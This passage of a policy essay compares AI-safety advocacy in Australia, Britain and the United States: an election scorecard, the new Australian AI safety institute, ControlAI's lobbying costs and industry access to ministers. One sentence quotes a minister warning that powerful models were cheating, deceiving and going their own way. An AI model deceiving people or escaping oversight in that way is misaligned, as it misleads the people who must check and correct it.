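A graphic published three days before the election with Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the Greens a green tick marked "Yes". Labor and the conservative Liberal–National Coalition, the two parties likely to form a government, each got an orange question mark. Voters could not tell from the question mark alone whether a party had ignored the questions or replied without committing itself.

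This is a common weakness of scorecards. A small party can promise almost anything because it will not have to keep its promises, while a party that expects to govern has good reason to be vague. The question mark does that party little harm unless voters care about the subject.

Labor won, and on 25 November 2025 its government announced an AI safety institute that would test AI systems, work with similar bodies abroad and publish research. Australians for AI Safety presented the announcement as a response to calls that safety advocates had been making since 2023 (*AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement*, 2025).

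The advocates may have helped over those two years, but the scorecard's contribution is doubtful. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Australia had already promised to create an institute, as the campaign pointed out when it launched. The campaign may have usefully reminded ministers of an overdue promise, but nobody has shown that it did.

The campaign had less success with its other request. The National AI Plan released in December relied mostly on existing laws and did not include an AI Act. By July 2026 a minister was warning that powerful models were "cheating, deceiving, going their own way" and describing the institute as "a national testing capability". Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, argued that the country needed to be more ambitious. Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but it does not require a company to act.

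### Cost, visibility and company money

ControlAI's method is very cheap by American standards. If each of its three parliamentary advisers costs £100,000 a year, which is a guess, sixteen months of their work would cost £400,000, or £3,200 per signature. Counting a dozen staff would raise the cost per signature to £12,800. The $13 million that Jobs and Democracy spent on Alex Bores would fund the three advisers for about thirty years.

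An MP's signature, however, gives a group much less influence than a seat in Congress. The British government controls most of the Commons' time, and its MPs usually vote as their leaders direct, so a sympathetic backbencher can rarely get a bill passed. Members of Congress are more independent, and they face public primaries in which outside advertising may help to replace them. American groups therefore have reason to spend more on each politician, though this does not show that their money is well spent.

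American groups could also brief lawmakers more often, as ControlAI does. It has taken the same approach in Washington, where the equivalent of just over one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months. Many American groups already lobby, but ControlAI's experience suggests that even a very small one can get meetings.

ControlAI and the Australian coalition were also more open with voters about what they wanted. ControlAI publishes its *Campaign Statement* online with the names of prominent supporters, and anyone who reads it learns that the group is worried about superintelligence. The advertisements for Foushee gave viewers little sign that the sponsor cared about AI. But far more people see a television advertisement than visit a lobbying group's website, and British MPs do not generally have to disclose whom they meet.

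Public First has accepted $40 million from Anthropic, but leading AI companies are unlikely to fund ControlAI, which wants to prohibit something they are trying to build. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among ControlAI's backers but doesn't say how much he gave or what share of the group's budget he provides. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, so a group that takes no money from AI companies may still depend on someone who has invested in them.

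AI companies in Britain have less need to finance candidates because they can talk to ministers directly. In a post based on government disclosures, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. Burnham also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the weekend before he called for guardrails. Meetings do not prove influence, and companies have legitimate reasons to talk to ministers, but limits on campaign spending do not reduce this access.
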